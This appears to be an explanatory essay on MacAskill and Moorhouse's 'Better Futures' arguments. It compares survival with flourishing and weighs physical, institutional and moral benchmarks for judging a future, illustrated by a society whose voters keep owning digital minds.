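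The essay's more systematic argument doesn't rely on the product model. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *fussy* if it implies that mostly-great futures have a probability of less than about 1% unless people try more seriously than they do today to bring about whatever is best. An *easygoing* view counts a wider range of futures as mostly great. The five-factor model is fussy by this test, since it gives a future only about a 0.6% chance of reaching half the benchmark.

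They argue that most plausible views are fussy. On a *linear* view, such as total utilitarianism, using twice the resources in the same way produces twice the value. They estimate that humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the feasible value. Controlling all those galaxies would not be enough either, because the best uses of resources are probably far better than typical ones.

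This argument assumes at least a one-in-10,000 chance of a future as good as one in which a civilisation puts nearly all those galaxies to their best use. If the chance is smaller, the best feasible future is a smaller or less well-run civilisation, and the Milky Way society scores higher against that benchmark. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people are likely to settle other star systems if they survive, which supports the assumption about size. It is harder to know how likely people are to find almost exactly the best use for what they settle. The narrower that target is, the more likely it is to lie beyond the 99.99th percentile.

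Linear views also have the extreme implication that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Some people avoid this by giving value an upper limit, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a limit rarely makes a view easygoing. Suppose the limit applies to the value of the whole universe. If the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, ours can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range value is again almost proportional to resources.

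If the limit applies only to the value that humanity adds, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad. Suppose common-sense utopia around one star takes us halfway to the limit for good things, and bad things count equally on a separate scale. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars would then lose half the possible value if it contained one star's worth of suffering, so it could not be mostly great. A view is easygoing if it instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. But then, if the good and bad in millions of galaxies exactly cancelled out, adding one common-sense utopia would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find hard to believe.

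The argument is fairly strong against people who assign numbers to whole futures. It doesn't apply to those who think some futures can't be ranked against each other, as Sen thinks is true of some pairs of policies. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside, and call the assumption that all futures are comparable very substantive.

People can still be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim at it. As a later essay in the series points out, very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers design them to fly. MacAskill's low estimate of flourishing therefore also depends on his doubts about whether future people will discover what is best and act on it.

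### MacAskill's arithmetic

MacAskill's main example puts the chance of survival at 0.8 and the value of the future given survival at 0.1, which he says is close to his own view. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible value. He then compares two complete successes:

- If we removed all the risk to survival, the expected value would rise from 8% to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points.
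- If we made every surviving future as good as the best feasible one, it would rise from 8% to 80%, a gain of 72 points.

The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising the value given survival from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

If S is the chance of survival and F is the value given survival, the ratio is S(1 − F) divided by (1 − S)F. It is very sensitive to the estimates. MacAskill calculates a ratio of 361 if S is 0.95 and F is 0.05, and 9,801 if they are 0.99 and 0.01. He and the economist Philip Trammell also consider a case where S is 0.65 and F is 0.5, which gives a ratio of only 1.9. When S and F are equal, the two problems are the same size. So someone who accepts MacAskill's figure for flourishing and thinks we have a 10% chance of survival has no reason to think flourishing is the larger problem.

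In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill accepts that the argument fails for people who are very pessimistic about survival. He cites estimates of 1% to 4% for extinction this century, and Toby Ord's estimate of 16% for all existential catastrophes. One commenter objected that the people who have worked longest on controlling advanced AI tend to be much more pessimistic. Another answered that pessimists are more likely to enter that field.

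MacAskill and Trammell add that the worlds we save may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and flourishing at 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and flourishing is 10%. But if we learn that we have just prevented a catastrophe, the chance that our world is badly run rises to 95%, and its expected flourishing falls to 1.9%. A commenter on the launch post replied that competition might make the world both more dangerous and more creative, so the worlds most in need of saving could be unusually good. MacAskill's example shows how large the effect could be, but its direction depends on what causes the danger.

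The figure of 36 compares the sizes of the two problems, and doesn't show how much progress anyone could make on either. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his case is the difficulty of making progress on flourishing, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are of similar priority.

### What changes with the benchmark

*Better Futures* uses "feasible" more narrowly than Estlund does, because its benchmark is a percentile, which depends on how *likely* futures are. As Estlund's chicken dance showed, people may be able to do things that they almost certainly never will. So a wonderful future that people could bring about by cooperating does not count towards the benchmark if they are too unlikely to cooperate. Estlund would call such a future hopeless but could still use it as a standard.

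Suppose the expected value of the future, given survival, is 10 units, and the 99.99th percentile is 100. People could also bring about a future worth 1,000 units, but they are so unlikely to do so that it lies beyond the percentile. With the chance of survival still at 0.8, we can repeat MacAskill's calculation using each future as the benchmark:

| | Benchmark of 100 units | Benchmark of 1,000 units |
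|---|---|---|
| Expected value given survival | 10 units (10%) | 10 units (1%) |
| Gain from removing all risk to survival | 2 units (2%) | 2 units (0.2%) |
| Gain from raising surviving futures to the benchmark | 72 units (72%) | 792 units (79.2%) |
| Ratio of the gains | 36 | 396 |

The two columns describe the same world. The ratio is eleven times larger in the second only because "perfecting" the future there means achieving more. MacAskill says that we are further from the "ceiling" on flourishing than from the ceiling on survival, but how much further therefore depends on where he puts the ceiling on flourishing. The ceiling on survival is fixed, because no probability can exceed 100%.

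The benchmark makes no difference when we compare actions whose effects we know. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and surviving futures have an expected value of 10 units. One programme would raise the chance of survival to 81%, which is worth 0.01 × 10, or 0.1 units. Another would raise the expected value of surviving futures to 10.2 units, which is worth 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16 units. The second programme is better by 0.06 units whichever benchmark we use.

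This can be easy to miss when improvements are given in percentages. MacAskill and Trammell calculate that raising flourishing by one percentage point does 8 times as much good as raising survival by one point. On the higher benchmark, the same calculation gives 80 times as much, because a point of flourishing is 10 units instead of the 1 unit it is on the lower benchmark. The 10-unit improvement would presumably be harder to achieve.

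We need the same care when we combine the size of a problem with its tractability, meaning how much of it a given effort would solve. A programme that added 0.9 units to the average surviving future would close 1% of a 90-unit gap, but only about 0.09% of a 990-unit gap. If we adjust tractability in this way, the choice of benchmark cancels out. But MacAskill and Trammell also use a rule of thumb that problems usually vary less in tractability than in scale. Anyone who applies that rule without checking it against the chosen benchmark could make work on flourishing look better just by imagining a better future.

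### When we are unsure which moral view is right

The benchmark *can* affect the ranking of actions if we use it to compare different moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides her confidence equally among three views. On the first, value has no upper limit and common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future. On the other two, value has an upper limit and common-sense utopia is worth 0.8. If a best feasible future counts as 1 on all three views, the average value of common-sense utopia is about 0.53. A 60% chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is worth 0.6 and so ranks above common-sense utopia.

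Now suppose we choose a rarer future as the benchmark, one that is ten times as good as the old benchmark on the first view but hardly any better on the others, because they are close to their limit. If the rarer future counts as 1 on every view, the old best feasible future is worth 0.1 on the first view and about 1 on the others. The 60% gamble is then worth 0.06 on the first view and 0.6 on each of the others, for an average of 0.42. Common-sense utopia is still worth about 0.53, so it now ranks above the gamble.

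Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this way of comparing views for a related reason. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within our reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If the best feasible future always counts as 1, people should have responded by cutting the weight they gave to views that put no upper limit on value to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. The alternatives they prefer give those views more influence, but don't all lead to the same choices. Using the best feasible future as the unit of value can therefore change what someone who is unsure about ethics should choose.

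### Futures worse than extinction

In the product model, every factor lies between 0 and 1, so no future can be worse than extinction. Critics of the series object that people could easily create a future worse than extinction, for example by spreading suffering animals to other planets or mistreating digital minds. Moorhouse replies that the essays leave out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely or unimportant. MacAskill and Trammell explicitly assume that the expected value of surviving futures is positive. If it were negative, raising the chance of survival would make things worse, and the ratio of 36 would be meaningless.

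A positive average can hide a large risk. An expected value of 10 units could mean that nearly all surviving futures are worth about 10, or that each is equally likely to be worth 40 or −20. In the second case, replacing the bad futures with empty ones would gain 0.8 × 0.5 × 20, or 8 units, which is four times the gain from removing all risk to survival. The figure of 10% is the same in both cases, although they call for quite different work.

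In the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, one commenter argued that promoting flourishing is safer than promoting survival, because survival is good only if the future is good. MacAskill agrees with the general point but accepts another commenter's reply that a particular attempt to promote flourishing can also go wrong. For instance, giving digital minds rights might protect them from abuse, but it might also let them outvote humans almost at once.

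Another commenter objected that getting through this century is not enough, because humanity could still die out in the next. MacAskill answers that a high risk in later centuries would reduce the value of both kinds of work by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. This is right if nothing we do now changes the later risk. If we could reduce that risk, doing so would be a third kind of work, though MacAskill thinks it would look more like promoting flourishing, since it might involve helping people make wiser decisions.

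Moorhouse has also warned that a very low score on this scale can make a good future sound barren. A future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could be a common-sense utopia, with far more joy, freedom and discovery than people have ever had. It scores low because something else would be enormously better, and raising the benchmark would lower its score further without making anyone who lived there less happy.

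## Should the benchmark be physical possibility, realistic institutions or a moral ideal?

A future can be wonderful to live in and still score badly, depending on what we compare it with. *Better Futures* uses a percentile as its benchmark, which combines what is physically possible with guesses about what people will do. We could instead compare a future with the best that is physically possible, with the best that people would reach under good institutions, or with what is morally required of them.

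Suppose that in a few centuries humanity is rich, free and at peace. It also runs billions of digital minds that can feel enjoyment and suffering, and people own them as they now own software. The voters could easily afford to protect these minds, but the one party that proposes this loses every election because most voters prefer things as they are. MacAskill worries about futures like this one. The minds might suffer, or their lives might be much worse than they could have been. Owning them might be wrong even if they enjoyed their work, and switching them off might be as bad as a death. He doesn't compare the three benchmarks on such a case, so we have to infer what each implies.

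### What physics allows

The physical benchmark is the best future that the laws of nature and the resources within reach would allow. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made an influential estimate of those resources. He asked how many human minds computers could run using the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. His figures were:

- about 10¹³ stars
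- 10⁴² computing operations a second from the resources of each star, using technology that engineers had already outlined
- 10¹⁷ operations a second for each human brain.

Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ minds existing at once. Bostrom concluded that each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ potential lives. Even if we count only biological humans, with 10 billion around each star, the loss is more than 10¹³ lives a second.

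Bostrom concluded from this that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few million years wastes only a small fraction of what they offer. He calculated that reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, extended the estimate to everything that we could ever affect. He put this at between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars and about 10⁷⁰ joules of energy, most of it dark energy, which nobody knows how to use. The usable amount is much less certain:

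- About 98% of matter is dark matter or very thin gas between galaxies, and may be useless.
- The volume within reach grows with the cube of travel speed, so spacecraft limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as light could.
- Stars give off less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole gives off 5.7%.
- In 500 billion years the universe may be so cold that erasing a bit of information takes a trillionth of the energy it takes now, though critics question how much a civilisation would gain by waiting.

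Even the estimate of the outer boundary could change, because Ord assumes that the density of dark energy stays constant. In *Dark Energy in the DESI Era*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) review measurements that suggest the density changes over time. The evidence has a significance of 2.8 to 3.8 standard deviations, depending on the data, and they consider it inconclusive. Some alternatives to constant dark energy would leave Ord's limits roughly the same, but others would require recalculating them.

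So the physical benchmark is far from precise, but it has the advantage that its uncertainty has little to do with politics. A socialist and a libertarian can accept the same estimate of the number of stars, and that estimate doesn't depend on how pessimistic they are about human nature.

The main weakness of this benchmark is that nobody may want to use the resources in the best way, or at all. *Life Versus Dark Energy* (2018) predicts that an advanced civilisation "determined to maximize" its use of energy will gather as many stars as it can. Bostrom assumed that future lives would be worth living, because any civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But the voters in our example can provide good conditions for digital minds and choose not to. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) also object to concentrating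 on catastrophe. They argue that doing so makes sense only if most futures are either nearly worthless or nearly the best, and that values, institutions and the distribution of power could also become locked in.

No physical law makes the voters prefer to own digital minds, so the physical benchmark doesn't count their preference as a limit on what can be achieved. It doesn't count the preference as a fault either, because it measures only lost value. The voters' refusal adds to that loss in the same way as a reachable galaxy that nobody visits.

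### What people would agree to

What people would do with such resources depends on their values and how they make decisions together. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would come to agree on what is best and, if not, whether they could still reach a very good future by trading.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that agreement will go far enough. People with different values now agree about health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people will pursue their ultimate aims more directly, and those aims differ. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start together and walk ten metres must still be close, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. Superintelligent advisers might not help, because people could choose advisers who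 share their assumptions, as politicians do now.

Greater wealth may not make people much more generous, even though they might give more once they run out of things to buy for themselves. Billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Moral progress may not continue by itself either. Many groups won better treatment by protesting and going on strike, but chickens cannot do this, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain.

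Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant society in the Milky Way, and a few want to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both groups would get nearly everything they want. Similarly, if most people care little about digital minds and could treat them better at low cost, a minority who care a lot could pay them to do so.

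Several things could prevent such bargains. A small ruling group might include nobody with the right values. A majority might ban what a minority values most, or an early decision might permanently close off the best futures. People could also use threats, for instance to mistreat digital minds unless those who care about them hand over resources. Timing matters too, because people may settle for a comfortable life before they become rich but want as many galaxies as they can get afterwards.

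After working through these arguments, MacAskill estimated that the future would achieve 5% to 10% of its potential if humanity survives. He had earlier said less than 1%. This forecast uses the best feasible future as its benchmark. Using the best result of realistic bargaining instead is a further step, but it has the advantage of directing attention to things people could work on now, such as preventing threats and protecting minorities.

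In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a society that is not yet ideal but is on track to become nearly as good as possible, even if nobody can say yet what that would involve. He thinks a society can prepare for a good future without describing it, just as a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life can still see that a good education would help. He adapts Rawls's idea of primary goods to whole societies, and suggests that nearly any society would benefit from abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a low risk of catastrophe. He would also keep many options open, help people reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win.

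He contrasts this with designing a perfect society and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He objects to the first because past utopias now look awful to us. He doubts that the second can settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for thought, a choice people may face during a rapid transition to superintelligence. His alternative resembles Barrett's proposal to make institutions better at improving themselves.

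It isn't clear, though, how to tell whether a society is on track without some idea of where it should go. The society in our example is rich, peaceful and stable, and its citizens argue freely. It has most of the items on MacAskill's list, which he calls provisional. But the digital minds may have no part in the debate, and the voters may never change their views. To decide whether this is a viatopia, we would have to know whether better arguments could still change the law, and probably also whether the law is wrong.

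Under the realistic benchmark, the voters' preference is a limit. Reformers can bargain around it, but they measure their success against the best outcome these voters would accept. This is useful for planning but can be too forgiving. If every party that cares about digital minds has bought all the protection it can afford, the society may score close to 100% while people still own those minds. Estlund anticipated this problem in a passage that appears in Crooked Timber's *A Little Bit Utopian?* (2013), where he wrote that the fact that we ought to make a concession "can hardly turn it into a non-concession".

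### What people owe digital minds

The same preference is a fault under a moral benchmark. The voters can vote for protection and would give up little by doing so. Estlund's answer to the objection that they never will is "I never said they would." If one owner has no excuse for mistreating a digital mind, neither do a billion owners with the same motives.

Suppose the society lacked the computing power to give every existing mind a decent life. If ought implies can, nobody would have a duty to do so. Cohen could still hold that the minds were getting less than their due, and that people ought to give them a decent life if they ever could.

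Critics usually complain that an ideal like this doesn't guide action. Estlund disagrees, because society could behave as the standard requires, and its refusal to do so doesn't change the requirement. This is a good answer for the voters, who only have to vote the other way. It is less helpful to the reforming party, which, as Enoch argued, has to treat the voters' refusal as a fact. The party must decide whether to demand full rights again or settle for a ban on cruelty, and the ideal doesn't show which would do more good.

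The ideal may also be mistaken. Someone who thinks only conscious experience matters may see nothing wrong with owning blissful digital minds, while someone who values autonomy may think it terrible. An ideal of justice also covers only part of what makes a future good. A society that stayed on Earth and wronged nobody could fully meet that ideal but use almost none of the resources that Ord counted.

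### Three scores for one society

Some made-up numbers illustrate how much the choice of benchmark matters. Suppose the society is worth 30 units. It would be worth 40 if the minority bought as much protection for digital minds as the voters would sell. It would be worth 100, at the same size, if the voters did everything they ought to for those minds. The best future that physics allows would be worth a million.

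| Benchmark | Value | Society's score | The voters' preference is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical possibility | 1,000,000 | 0.003% | neither a limit nor a fault |
| Realistic institutions | 40 | 75% | a limit |
| Moral ideal | 100 | 30% | a fault |

Comparing the figures helps to explain what has gone wrong. The society lacks 10 units because people have not made the available bargains, and another 60 because the voters refuse to do what they should. It lacks the remaining 999,900 because it is small and doesn't make the best use of what physics allows. The last figure depends heavily on the moral view used to calculate it. On a view that puts an upper limit on value, the best physically possible future might be worth only 120 units, and the voters' refusal would then account for most of the loss.

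### When technology can change the voters

If people could change one another's motives, the realistic benchmark would become unstable. Suppose a new device lets voters feel what digital minds feel, and most voters become willing to support full protection. The best achievable result rises from 40 units to 100. The society still achieves 30 units, so its score falls from 75% to 30% and stays there until parliament changes the law, although the digital minds are no worse off.

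The opposite case is more worrying. Suppose the owners use the technology to make the voters' preference permanent and to stop the minority from buying protection. The best achievable result falls to 30 units, so the society now scores 100% because the owners have made improvement impossible. Fixing the benchmark at a chosen date would prevent people from raising their score by destroying their own options. Moorhouse and MacAskill fix their percentile benchmark for a similar reason.

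It is hard to predict whether technology would raise or lower the realistic benchmark. In their essay on compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make contracts more reliable and bargaining easier, which would help trade. But they also expect people to be able to redesign their own minds, which could leave people with much less in common.

A moral benchmark is steadier. In *Explanation and Justification*, Johannsen (2016) argues that principles that don't rest on facts are especially useful when the limits on what people can do are changing, and that limits which seem permanent sometimes change unexpectedly. For instance, if everyone believed digital minds could not survive without owners, lawmakers might settle for rules requiring owners to be kind. Someone who remembered why kindness mattered would be better prepared to revise those rules if the belief proved false.

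Even so, engineers could redesign the digital minds as well as the voters. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that such minds might genuinely enjoy servitude that is still bad. Making them enjoy it could close much of the gap between the society and the ideal if pleasure is all that matters, but if autonomy matters, the gap could stay as wide as before and become harder to notice. So a moral benchmark stays fixed only for people who have settled on a moral view.

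The physical benchmark already allows for any motives that a physically possible mind could have, so using it would change little. But it includes futures that people could reach only by rewriting every voter's brain by force. A reader who sees a score of 0.003% may not realise that some of the missing value could be gained only by means that nobody should use.

### Harm on the way

Moving part of the way towards an ideal can make things worse, as the theory of the second best showed. This is a danger with all three benchmarks.

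Someone guided by physical possibility might want to settle other galaxies quickly. If the law on digital minds stayed the same, this would multiply the number of minds that people own, and if those minds had bad lives, the larger civilisation could be worse. The first settlers might also keep control of what they took. Ord's figures are a good argument for patience. Each year of delay loses about one part in 5 billion of the volume we could affect, so a thousand years of debate about digital minds would lose about one part in 5 million. Any larger proportional improvement in how the settlers lived would more than make up for this, provided the delay didn't make a catastrophe more likely.

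Improving institutions in the wrong order could also do harm. MacAskill wants viatopia to be stable enough that people can't easily overturn it. But a society that became stable before its citizens had thought seriously about digital minds might make ownership of them permanent. Perfectly enforceable contracts could backfire by letting people make credible threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, carrying out even a few threats could cancel much of the future's value.

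Reformers who follow a moral ideal could make a similar mistake. If a parliament abolished the ownership of digital minds but nobody had a duty to pay for their computing, the former owners might switch them off. If the parliament gave each digital mind a vote, they could soon outvote humans, which MacAskill thinks could be a disaster if there is something distinctively important about human values. The practical steps in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* include working out what rights, if any, AIs should have. It would be sensible to do this before granting them every right at once.

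### Reporting more than one figure

These differences are a reason to report several benchmarks together, though this is an inference from the arguments and neither MacAskill nor Estlund proposes it. The physical benchmark helps people judge how much is at stake and how much would be lost through delay. The realistic one helps them choose the next reform, and the moral one shows which losses people could have avoided by behaving better. Each figure needs a date, a list of the facts assumed, and the moral view used to assign values.

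Several figures could give a false impression of precision, especially since nobody can measure the value of a civilisation in units. They don't show which programme to fund, since that depends on what each would achieve. Advocates could also still quote whichever figure suited them.

But advocates can do that already, and a single figure makes the choice harder to see. In our example, the government could announce that the society achieves 75% of its potential, while the reforming party says 30%. Both could be right, because only the government has counted the voters' refusal to protect digital minds among the limits on what is possible.
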